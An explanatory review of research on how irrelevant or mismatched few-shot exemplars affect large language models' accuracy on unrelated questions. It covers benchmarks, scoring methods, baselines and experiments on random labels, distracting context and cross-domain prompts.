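# How irrelevant few-shot exemplars mislead large language models on unrelated questions

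## How few-shot prompting works and how its effect is measured

Few-shot prompting is a common way to get a useful answer from a large language model, a computer program that continues text. The prompt contains some solved problems, called exemplars (many papers say "demonstrations" or "shots"), followed by the problem the user wants solved, called the target question. The exemplars usually cover the same subject as the target question, but a prompt may instead put a solved biology problem before a question about acids. Researchers who have measured how such irrelevant exemplars affect accuracy report anything from large losses to small gains. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they put in the prompt and how they decided whether an answer was right.

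### How a prompt acts on a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the notation of Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, the model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$P(x_n \mid x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

To produce text, the software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Everything earlier in the prompt, including unrelated material, is to the right of the bar. The formula does not mark a genetics problem as irrelevant to a chemistry question that follows it, so if the model ignores the genetics problem, it learned to do so in training.

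In in-context learning, a model uses examples in its prompt to shape its answer, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this the standard way to use exemplars. They trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it under three conditions. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction in plain language, a one-shot prompt added a single exemplar, and a few-shot prompt contained as many exemplars as would fit, typically 10 to 100. They did not settle whether a model learns a new task from the exemplars or recognises one from its training.

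Exemplars raised GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, from 14.4% with none to 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, the score fell from 76.2% with no exemplars to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with many. The zero-shot prompt for LAMBADA had a different layout, which makes its score harder to compare with the others, but Brown and colleagues suspected that models need several exemplars to recognize the fill-in-the-blank pattern. All these exemplars came from the same task as the target question.

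### A genetics problem before a chemistry question

Here is a short prompt in which the exemplar and the target question come from different subjects:

```
Question: In pea plants, the allele for purple flowers is dominant
over the allele for white flowers. A gardener crosses two plants that
each carry one allele of each kind. What fraction of the offspring
should have white flowers?
(A) 0   (B) 1/4   (C) 1/2   (D) 3/4
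Answer: B

Question: Hydrochloric acid is a strong acid. What is the pH of a
0.01 mol/L solution at 25 °C?
(A) 0.01   (B) 1   (C) 2   (D) 12
Answer:
```

The correct continuation is C, because hydrochloric acid splits up completely in water, giving a hydrogen ion concentration of 10⁻² mol/L and a pH of 2. The genetics answer is also correct, but it doesn't help with the chemistry. The exemplar does show the format, with four options and a single letter after the word "Answer". It also has a B in the position where the model must now produce a letter, and a model that repeated the B would be wrong.

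The form turns out to be a good part of what exemplars contribute even when they are relevant. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, gave four models, among them ChatGPT and Llama 2, five random exemplars from the same task on each of nine classification datasets. They followed every question from the zero-shot to the few-shot prompt and split the change in accuracy into parts. Some of it came from answers that had used a label outside the permitted set, or a permitted label in wording the scoring script did not recognise, and that now came out in the expected form. The remainder they called discrimination:

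$$\frac{n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}} - n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N}$$

The counts here cover only questions whose answers had the expected form under both prompts, and *N* is the total number of questions. The gains from labels and wording were positive for every model and dataset. Discrimination was small and erratic, and on each dataset it was negative for at least one model. An instruction that listed the permitted labels did about as well as the exemplars. These results suggest that a genetics exemplar could provide much of the benefit of a chemistry exemplar, at least on classification tasks and with models of that generation.

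Exemplars can also show the working. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps to each exemplar's answer. In the prompt above, the line "Answer: B" would become "Each parent passes on the white allele with probability 1/2, so 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the offspring get two of them. The answer is (B)." A model that follows the pattern writes out its own steps before it gives a letter. With eight such exemplars, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems. Small models gained nothing and produced fluent but illogical steps. When the exemplar is irrelevant, this format puts a whole line of reasoning about alleles before the chemistry question, instead of a single letter.

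A genetics problem can end up before a chemistry question without anyone intending it. A developer may write one template with a few exemplars and use it for every user's question. Wei and colleagues used a single set of eight exemplars for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. Sharing exemplars is harmless there because all four contain word problems, but less obviously so when the questions cover every school subject. Benchmark harnesses, the programs that run many question sets on many models, attach stored exemplars automatically, and a wrong setting can attach exemplars from another subject. Other systems search a collection for exemplars that resemble each new question, an approach that *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) surveys. If the collection holds no acid-base problems, the closest match may come from biology. Chat software normally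 sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new message, so a student who asks about acids just after having a genetics problem solved creates much the same prompt.

### The question sets

Experiments on irrelevant exemplars often use four public benchmarks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a collection of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives about 25% accuracy. MMLU also includes five fixed exemplars for every subject, so an experimenter can easily build a mismatched prompt by replacing one subject's exemplars with another's.

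By 2024 the best models scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. It has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options per question (9.47 on average), so random guessing scores a little over 10%. They merged MMLU's 57 subjects into the 14 disciplines and chose five exemplars with worked reasoning for each discipline, so even in ordinary use a question can follow exemplars from a neighbouring field.

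GPQA Diamond is much smaller, with 198 four-option questions in graduate-level science. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the questions were selected because both expert annotators had answered them correctly and most of the skilled non-experts had not. The chance level is again 25%. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology, so a single biology question changes the biology score by more than five percentage points. Even over all 198 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Running both prompts on the same questions removes some of that noise, but a drop of two or three points is still weak evidence of a real difference between the prompts.

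*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) presents GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and end in a number. The problems have no answer options, so a model that guesses will get almost none of them right. When a GSM8K exemplar precedes an MMLU question, or the reverse, the two differ in answer format as well as subject.

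### Two ways to score an answer

Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D right after "Answer:" and taking the highest as its choice, without having the model generate any text. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) still scores MMLU this way. Suppose that, for the chemistry question on its own, a model gives A 0.05, B 0.30, C 0.45 and D 0.02, with the remaining 0.18 spread over other tokens. It scores a point because C, the correct answer, has the highest probability of the four. If the genetics exemplar moves B to 0.36 and C to 0.39, the model still scores the point, so the shift does not affect its accuracy. If B rises to 0.40 and C falls to 0.35, the model loses the point.

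A variant compares the full text of the options instead of their letters. The log-probability of an option *y* after a prompt *x* is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Longer options add more negative terms to the score, so evaluators often divide the score by the option's length *m*. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of three-option mathematics questions, uses this method for models with public weights.

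The alternative is to let the model write its answer and have a program find the choice in the text. The program that Wang and colleagues use for MMLU-Pro looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then tries a looser pattern, and picks an option at random if both fail. Other programs mark an unreadable answer wrong, so a failure to extract the answer can look like a loss of ability. Written answers let the model work through a problem before choosing, which matters on hard questions. GPT-4o gained 19% on MMLU-Pro from chain-of-thought prompting, whereas most models had done better on the original MMLU by answering directly.

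Experimenters often cannot choose which method to use, because many companies that sell access to their models reveal only a few of the probabilities or none. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, notes that GPT-4o's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens, while the interfaces of Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and several reasoning models (models trained to write out extended reasoning before answering) did not support the probability-based method. Experiments can therefore track small shifts in probability on open models, but must rely on the written answer for most commercial ones.

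The way answers are scored can affect results more than any exemplar. Biderman and colleagues tested an older open model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on the easy portion of ARC, a set of school science questions. It scored 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, but 26.5%, about chance, when it had to pick a letter from a list of options in the prompt. The model had the knowledge in both cases but could not use the lettered format. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, compared three programs that all supposedly administered MMLU. According to Biderman and colleagues, the scores differed widely and even the ranking of the models changed. Two studies of irrelevant exemplars may therefore disagree because they score answers differently, even if neither made a mistake.

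### What to compare the score with

Accuracy with irrelevant exemplars shows their effect only when compared with a baseline. The zero-shot baseline is the accuracy on the same questions with no exemplars, and the matched baseline is the accuracy with exemplars from the same subject and task. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues measured about 37.7% for GPT-3 with no exemplars and 43.9% with up to five from the right subject. If exemplars from other subjects had given 40%, accuracy would have been 2.3 points above the zero-shot baseline but 3.9 points below the matched one. The zero-shot comparison is useful for deciding whether to remove old material from a prompt, and the matched comparison for testing whether an exemplar's subject matters.

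A matched baseline should also keep the number, order and layout of the exemplars the same, because these affect scores on their own. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reordering the same exemplars raised GPT-3's score from 54.3% to 93.4% on a two-way sentiment task. Later models and benchmarks are steadier, but Wang and colleagues still found that scores varied by 4% to 5% on MMLU and by about 2% on MMLU-Pro across 24 prompt styles. A drop of that size after a change of exemplars may have nothing to do with their subject.

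Papers also differ in how they express a loss. Going from GPT-3's 43.9% to 37.7% is a fall of 6.2 percentage points. The relative drop divides that fall by the baseline:

$$\frac{43.9 - 37.7}{43.9} \approx 14\%$$

The same 6.2-point drop from a baseline of 90% would be a relative drop of only 7%. Weak models therefore look more fragile in relative terms than strong models that lose the same number of correct answers.

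Guessing limits how far a multiple-choice score should fall. If irrelevant exemplars reduced GPT-3 to choosing at random among four options, its accuracy would fall from 43.9% to about 25%, a relative drop of 43%. A model with a perfect score would lose 75%. If a model's reported accuracy falls well below chance, lost knowledge cannot fully explain the drop. Either something is also steering the model towards wrong options, or the scoring program is failing to parse its answers.

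## What makes an exemplar irrelevant

An exemplar can differ from the target question in several ways, and papers on "irrelevant" exemplars do not all study the same one. In a subject mismatch, the exemplar and the target question share a task and a format but come from different fields of knowledge. In a task mismatch, they ask for different kinds of work, such as summarising a text and then solving an equation. In a format mismatch, they call for differently shaped answers, such as a letter and a number. Before the four-option question about the pH of hydrochloric acid, the mismatches could look like this:

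| Exemplar before the pH question | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| The four-option problem about pea plants, with the answer B | Subject |
| A paragraph about acids and four possible summaries, with the letter of the best one | Task |
| "What is the pH of 0.1 mol/L hydrochloric acid? Answer: 1" | Format |
| A four-option question about acids, with the wrong letter after "Answer:" | None, but the answer is wrong |

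An exemplar's relevance depends on how it relates to the target question, while its correctness depends only on its own question and answer. The acid question is therefore still relevant when it is given the wrong letter, and the pea-plant problem is irrelevant even though its answer is right. If an experiment changes relevance and correctness at the same time, researchers can't tell which change affected accuracy.

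These definitions depend on an exemplar's content, not its effect on the score. Some experiments with exemplars from other tasks have found that irrelevant exemplars sometimes help, which would be impossible by definition if "irrelevant" meant "unhelpful".

### Cases near the boundary

A genetics problem before a biochemistry question is a subject mismatch only if the two count as different subjects, and a question about how cells copy DNA could belong to either. Experimenters can use the benchmark's own subject headings, but MMLU has many more than MMLU-Pro, so two questions can fall under different subjects in MMLU and the same subject in MMLU-Pro. An average over all pairs of subjects also combines pairs of closely related subjects with pairs of distant ones, such as law and physics.

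An exemplar from one subject can show a method that a question in another subject needs. Suppose the exemplar asks how many of 400 pea plants will have white flowers if purple and white occur in the ratio 3:1. The answer is 400 × 1/4 = 100. The target question is about two resistors in series, with resistances in the ratio 3:1 and 12 volts across the pair, and asks for the voltage across the smaller one. The answer is 12 × 1/4 = 3 volts. Both solutions convert the 3:1 ratio into a share of 1/4 and multiply it by the total. So if subject mismatch has a small average effect, some mismatched exemplars could still be helping by supplying a useful method while others interfere.

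A biology exemplar with a letter answer differs in both subject and answer format from a chemistry question that needs a number. If a model then answers "B" when asked for a pH, it has copied the exemplar's answer format, and it might have done the same after a chemistry exemplar with a letter answer. To separate the effects of subject and format, an experimenter needs to test the same question in four prompts, each with a different exemplar: chemistry with a numerical answer (the matched baseline), biology with a numerical answer, chemistry with a letter answer, and biology with a letter answer.

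### Random labels and unrelated text

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, took exemplars apart in much this way. They used six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and scored each by two methods. The direct method picks the label *y* with the highest probability after the exemplars and the target question *x*. The channel method turns this round and picks the label after which the text of the question is most probable:

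$$\text{direct: } \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x) \qquad \text{channel: } \arg\max_{y} P(x \mid y_1, x_1, \dots, y_k, x_k, y)$$

The prompts contained 16 exemplars. The target questions came from 26 datasets, 16 for classification (such as sentiment or hate speech) and 10 for multiple choice. The two largest models ran on only six of the 26 datasets.

Min and colleagues first gave each exemplar a random label from the permitted set. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Some individual drops were larger. On a set of sentences from financial news, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by nearly 14 points. Even so, exemplars with only wrong labels produced higher scores than no exemplars.

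They then varied the other ingredients on nine of the datasets, with GPT-J and with MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 that had extra training on prompts made of exemplars. The examples below come from the financial sentences, where the correct label for the sentence about Panostaja is "neutral":

| Exemplars | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." → negative | 0 to 5 points below correct labels (all models) |
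| Text from an unrelated corpus, random labels | "Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition." → neutral | 3 to 16 points below random labels in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words as labels | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." → wave | 5 to 16 points below random labels with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Text without labels, or labels without text | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." | Close to no exemplars, or worse |

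The unrelated text, taken from a collection of web news called CC-News, is the closest of these to a subject mismatch. It hurt performance more than random labels did, and with GPT-J and the direct method it pushed multiple-choice accuracy below the zero-shot baseline. The exception was MetaICL with the direct method, which kept 95% of the benefit of ordinary exemplars in classification and 82% in multiple choice. But these exemplars, such as a line about a lithograph labeled "neutral", contain no question and have random labels, so the results can't show how a coherent, correct biology exemplar would affect a model's answer to a chemistry question.

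The result for random English words bears on format mismatch, and later work has made it more striking. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, confirmed that random labels do little harm, then gave six base models (models without instruction training) eight exemplars all labelled "cat". When the target question described a dog, accuracy was 12% or lower. That figure covers only the dog questions; a model that always answered "cat" would get every cat question right, so its accuracy over both kinds would look like guessing. When Liu used five nonsense words as labels, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. According to Liu, the model treats the labels in the answer position as the complete list of possible answers. If so, a biology exemplar that ends in "B" might make a number less likely after it, however well the model can otherwise answer questions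 about acids. The largest model had 8 billion weights, though, and the effect was much weaker in an instruction-trained Llama model with its usual chat layout.

Long and colleagues offer an explanation for the small effect of random labels. When they replaced every correct label with a wrong one, the exemplars were still about as good at getting the model to use the permitted labels and wording. They helped far less with choosing the right label, but that help had been small to begin with, so the overall score fell much less. In free-text tasks, exemplars also passed on their style. ChatGPT's summaries of chat conversations scored 28.8 on an automatic comparison with human summaries after ordinary exemplars, and 26.7 after exemplars with the same content in more formal language. So a format mismatch can be a difference in style as well as a letter in place of a number.

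Correct labels matter more when the exemplars resemble the target question. When Long and colleagues chose exemplars only from classes other than the right one, the most similar exemplars did more harm than randomly chosen ones, because models tended to follow the labels of similar texts. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), random labels significantly lowered performance on almost all datasets when the exemplars were close to the question. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a direct reply to Min and colleagues, found that the effect of correct labels depended on the experimental set-up, especially the wordiness of the prompt template and the size of the model.

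*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings for political texts. Models sorted news reports and party programmes into categories and were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For reports of violence in Pakistan, 20 similar exemplars raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.548 to 0.774. When the experimenters swapped the labels on the same exemplars, the predictions changed with them. Random exemplars lowered the score in all 12 comparisons, although they came from the same dataset and so matched the target question in subject, task and format. The claim that labels hardly matter therefore holds, at most, for older models given random exemplars.

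### Correct exemplars that lower accuracy

Even a correct exemplar can hurt. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define correctness and usefulness separately. An exemplar with input $x_i$ and answer $y_i$ is correct if the rule of the task, $g$, gives that answer:

$$y_i = g(x_i)$$

Its usefulness is the change in the error rate $R$ on some set of target questions $Q$ when the experimenter removes it from the set of exemplars $D$:

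$$\Delta R_Q(D, i) = R_Q(D \setminus i) - R_Q(D)$$

If the error rate is 10% without the exemplar and 8% with it, the exemplar's value is +2 points, which means it helps. A negative value means it hurts. Unlike an exemplar's correctness, this value depends on the other exemplars and the target questions.

To test how far the two can come apart, Qiu and colleagues edited film reviews so that the sentiment changed, and updated the label to match. "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "positive", became "I can't say" the same thing, with the label "negative". Each prompt had 32 exemplars and repeated an instruction to label the sentiment. As a control, the experimenters put neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" in place of the reviews. The table gives accuracy on ordinary reviews, in per cent, averaged over 100 random runs:

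| Model | No exemplars | Unaltered exemplars | All altered, still correct | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

With altered exemplars, Llama-2-7B scored little better than chance, and the four smaller models in the table all fell below their zero-shot baseline. The scores of the two largest models hardly changed. Extraction failures can't explain the losses, because the software restricted the models to valid labels. The test set is small (it probably has 110 reviews, since the zero-shot scores are all multiples of 1/110), but drops of 30 or 40 points are far too large to be explained by sample size.

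The neutral facts did much less harm, though they were off topic and no label could be correct for them. Qiu and colleagues argue that the altered reviews make a reversal of sentiment stand out, and that the model then applies that reversal to ordinary reviews. This seems plausible, since a model that relies on single words would treat a "negative" label after "wonderful" much like a wrong label. Consistent with this explanation, a small number of altered exemplars did less damage when their wording differed more from the originals.

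The same exemplars were more useful when the target questions had the same kind of edit. On altered reviews, Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.3% after unaltered exemplars, 99.2% after altered ones, and 79.1% with none. Llama-2-7B rose from 48.0% to 88.7%, still below the 93.6% it scored with no exemplars. Two of the smallest models got worse instead. The position of the altered exemplars also mattered. With 28 of the 32 exemplars altered, Llama-2-7B scored 70.1% when the altered ones came first and 58.1% when they came last, next to the target question. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher when they came last.

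Altering the exemplars did less harm on harder tasks. Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to logic-puzzle exemplars and shuffled their premises, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. On the hard puzzles, Llama-3.1-70B scored 58.3% with no exemplars, 75.0% with eight unaltered ones and 69.7% with eight altered ones, so even the altered exemplars helped a lot. Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3%, 85.9% and 84.6% in the same three conditions. It may have done slightly better with no exemplars, though gaps that small could be noise.

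An exemplar with a correct answer is thus a true instance of its own task, but it may not raise accuracy and may even lower it below the zero-shot baseline. The altered film reviews also had the same subject, task and format as the target questions, so they were fully relevant by the definitions above. If accuracy falls after a biology exemplar, the cause may be something particular to that exemplar, such as its wording, rather than its subject. Experiments on subject mismatch need several exemplars from each subject to rule this out.

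### Irrelevant sentences and retrieved passages

Two other lines of research also use the phrase "irrelevant context", but put the irrelevant material somewhere else. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts it inside the target question. The paper's dataset, GSM-IC, starts from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of its prompting methods could solve. One problem asks how old Jessica is now, given that she is six years older than Claire and Claire will be 20 in two years. The altered version adds a sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, but the answer is still 24.

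With one worked exemplar, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions altered by adding an irrelevant sentence. It solved every altered version of only 6% of the original problems. A common error was to use the number from the added sentence in the calculation. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was on another topic, such as somebody's shoe size (80.7%).

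The exemplars in this experiment were relevant arithmetic problems, but their number and content still made a difference. Shi and colleagues compared their single exemplar, which took two steps to solve, with a set of four that included longer problems:

| Target questions | One exemplar | Four exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GSM8K problems | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| Irrelevant sentence, two steps | 73.6% | 78.0% |
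| Irrelevant sentence, more than two steps | 70.8% | 69.4% |

They conclude that more exemplars can make a prompt less robust because the model fits them too closely. The table only weakly supports this, since the four exemplars helped with the two-step problems and lowered accuracy on the longer ones by only 1.4 points. The drop on longer problems was 5.4 points when the prompt also included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the exemplar itself, with a solution that ignored it, raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 76.8%.

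An irrelevant sentence inside a word problem is harder to ignore than an irrelevant exemplar. School problems normally contain only what the solver needs, so every number appears to matter. An irrelevant exemplar is a separate problem with its own answer, and a model can ignore it without misreading the target question. But the exemplar also demonstrates a format and a way of answering, which the irrelevant sentence does not. A 23-point drop on GSM-IC is therefore a poor guide to how a biology exemplar would affect a model's answers.

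Irrelevant text can also come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt as evidence. *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested passages that did not contain the answer, with three degrees of relatedness to the question. When the question was where the basketball player Julius Erving was born, the unrelated passage described another man's house in Baltimore. The partially related passage joined a text about Erving to a text about Baltimore. The related passage, written by GPT-4 Turbo, described Erving playing a memorable game in Baltimore.

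Wu and colleagues recorded each model's answer without a passage. They then offered that answer, the misleading one and "I'm not sure" as options, and counted how often the model switched. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to the misleading answer in 5.5% of cases after an unrelated passage and 22.5% after a related one. The rates were 8.2% and 15.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, and 72.2% and 83.5% for the much weaker Llama2-7B. These rates measure changed answers, not lost accuracy, since the original answer could have been wrong.

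Related text misled the models more often than unrelated text, but it didn't make GPT-3.5 Turbo give up its original answer more often overall. That model chose "I'm not sure" 72.3% of the time after an unrelated passage and 28.3% after a related one. Including the cases where it switched to the misleading answer, it gave up its original answer 78% of the time after unrelated text and 51% after related text. For GPT-4 Turbo, the totals were 17% after unrelated text and 24% after related text. The multiple-choice format also made misleading answers more common. In a later test that mixed three related but useless passages with one useful passage, Llama2-7B chose the misleading answer 42.4% of the time from a list of options, but gave it only 14.1% of the time when it answered freely.

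A passage contains claims about the world, which a model that relies on the prompt may adopt. A solved genetics problem contains no claim about the pH of an acid, so it can't mislead a model in quite the same way. But models gave wrong answers more often with the on-topic sentences in GSM-IC and the related passages about Erving than with less related text. If exemplars have a similar effect, a genetics problem should do more harm before a biochemistry question than before an optics question, unless its similarity to biochemistry also makes it more useful.

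## Science questions after exemplars from other subjects

Experiments that put science or exam questions after exemplars from other subjects have reported very different losses in accuracy. In the worst case, one model lost 73% of its accuracy, while in another set of tests, 11 models lost about two percentage points on average. The difference seems to come mostly from where the instructions were placed in the prompt and from answers that a scoring program could not read, and much less from the subject of the exemplars.

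### One biology question before chemistry and physics

The closest test to the genetics-then-chemistry prompt is by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Schema for In-Context Learning*. To imitate a retrieval system that fetches the wrong example, they used one of the biology questions in GPQA Diamond as the exemplar and the chemistry and physics questions as targets. They tried an ordinary prompt, which showed the exemplar and then the target question, and their own method, in which the model first outlined the target question in general terms, revised the outline in light of the exemplar, and then answered.

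Both kinds of prompt did worse with the biology exemplar, though the outline method lost less accuracy. The written results give the direction of the change but not its size for each model, and they don't include a zero-shot baseline. The biology question may have lowered accuracy below what the models achieve without an exemplar, or it may have been less useful than a chemistry exemplar. The test also used only one biology question, whose wording could have lowered accuracy, as the wording of the altered film reviews did in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues.

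Chen and colleagues do give figures by model for a related test, in which the exemplar became less and less similar to the target question. GPT-4o wrote three new questions for each GPQA question, at three levels of similarity. "Similar" questions needed only the knowledge that solved the original, and "different" ones needed more and had little connection to it. The table gives accuracy on the chemistry questions after one exemplar, in per cent:

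| Model | Essentially the same | Similar | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 55.9 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.8 | 36.6 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.8 | 25.8 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 58.1 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| Ministral | 73.1 | 37.6 | 28.0 |

An exemplar nearly identical to the target question reveals much of the solution, so the steep fall after the first column mostly reflects the loss of that help. The change from "similar" to "different" exemplars is more relevant here, but its effect is less consistent. It lowered chemistry accuracy for four of the six models, but physics accuracy for only two. Similarity also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o scored 69.9% on the chemistry questions when it saw five retrieved exemplars of low similarity instead of one generated exemplar. The generated exemplars may have had some other fault.

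Even exemplars that closely match the target question can lower accuracy. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 university-level calculation problems with either no exemplars or ten. The exemplars used the same formula as the target question with different numbers, and listed the inputs and the answer without any working. Accuracy fell from 66.0% to 59.8% in chemistry and from 88.3% to 72.7% in economics. It hardly changed in physics and biology, and rose from 55.3% to 68.7% in geoscience. A single exemplar lowered chemistry accuracy to 61.4%.

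According to Jang and colleagues, the exemplars made the model less likely to derive an answer from the scientific law and more likely to estimate it from the numbers in the prompt. In one economics problem with the answer 1481.5, the model worked out the right quantity of goods, then interpolated between two exemplars and got 1544.8. A biology exemplar has no numbers that a model could use this way in a chemistry problem, so it might do less harm than a chemistry exemplar. If the model did score below the zero-shot baseline after a biology exemplar, that wouldn't prove that the change of subject did the harm, because a chemistry exemplar might have had the same effect.

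### Hundreds of exemplars before each question

The 73% loss comes from a much larger experiment in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025). The team, at the bank NatWest, tested how a long conversation affects a model's answer to a new question. They used all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before each question they placed MMLU questions with their correct answers, formatted as earlier turns in the conversation, until the prompt reached about 4,000, 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. Some conversations exceeded 1,000 messages, the Claude models' limit. At two messages per exemplar, the longest prompts probably held around 500 exemplars or more, and the shortest around 30. The team ran every condition three times, each time with a new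 selection of exemplars and reshuffled answer options.

The exemplars came from either a "same-domain" group of 15 subjects in science, medicine and mathematics or a "cross-domain" group of 18 others, such as history, law and marketing. Only two of the same-domain subjects are chemistry, while seven are biology or medicine. A genetics problem before a chemistry question therefore counts as "same domain", and most of the same-domain exemplars before a chemistry question came from some other science. In the terms used here, both groups involve subject mismatch, so the experiment compares nearby subjects with distant ones and has no matched baseline.

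Hankache and colleagues also varied the position of the task description, the instructions that tell the model to answer a multiple-choice question and in what format. In one version the description appeared once, at the top of the conversation, so nearly 64,000 tokens of exemplars could separate it from the target question. In the other it appeared at the top and again just before the target question. The table gives accuracy with 64,000-token prompts, in per cent; the last row averages the six models:

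| Model | No exemplars | Science, description at top | Non-science, description at top | Science, description repeated | Non-science, description repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 44.1 | 35.5 | 48.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1 | 29.3 | 20.5 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.2 | 38.0 | 19.0 | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.5 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 35.9 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | 47.3 | 46.0 | 55.2 | 53.4 |
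| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.6 | 34.0 | 12.8 | 47.5 | 43.8 |
| Average | 46.2 | 37.9 | 27.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 |

With the description only at the top, Gemini Flash's accuracy fell 34.8 points after non-science exemplars, a relative drop of 73%. Claude Sonnet lost 54% of its accuracy and GPT-4o lost 32%. The smallest relative drops were 16% for Gemini Pro, the strongest of the six models, and 14% for Claude Haiku, the weakest, so general ability doesn't predict the loss. With these exemplars, Haiku scored well above Sonnet, the larger model from the same company.

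The accuracy gap between science and non-science exemplars mostly appeared as the prompts grew longer. At 4,000 tokens, Gemini Flash had already lost about a third of its accuracy, but the exemplars' subject made little difference. It scored 31.3% after science exemplars and 30.5% after non-science ones. At 16,000 tokens, the scores were 34.0% and 18.0%. GPT-4o did slightly better after non-science exemplars at 4,000 tokens (46.1% against 44.9%) and did worse after them only in longer prompts. Claude Sonnet was the exception, scoring 37.5% after science exemplars and 24.9% after non-science ones at just 4,000 tokens.

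### Answers the scoring program could not read

Hankache and colleagues read the models' responses and identified three kinds of error. The model either chose the wrong option, chose the right option but wrote it in a form the scoring program could not read (an extraction failure), or did not answer the question at all, for instance because it got stuck repeating the same tokens. They name formatting as the most important cause of the low scores when the description appeared only at the top, but give no counts.

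Suppose the program looks for the word "Answer:" followed by a letter. In reply to the earlier question about hydrochloric acid, one model writes "The pH is 2" and another writes `\boxed{C}`, the command for a boxed C in the typesetting language LaTeX. Both are right, but the program marks them wrong because neither has a letter after "Answer:". Hankache and colleagues found answers in LaTeX, against the instructions, which surprised them because every exemplar in the prompt showed the required format. Long and colleagues, by contrast, found that exemplars helped mainly by getting answers into the expected form.

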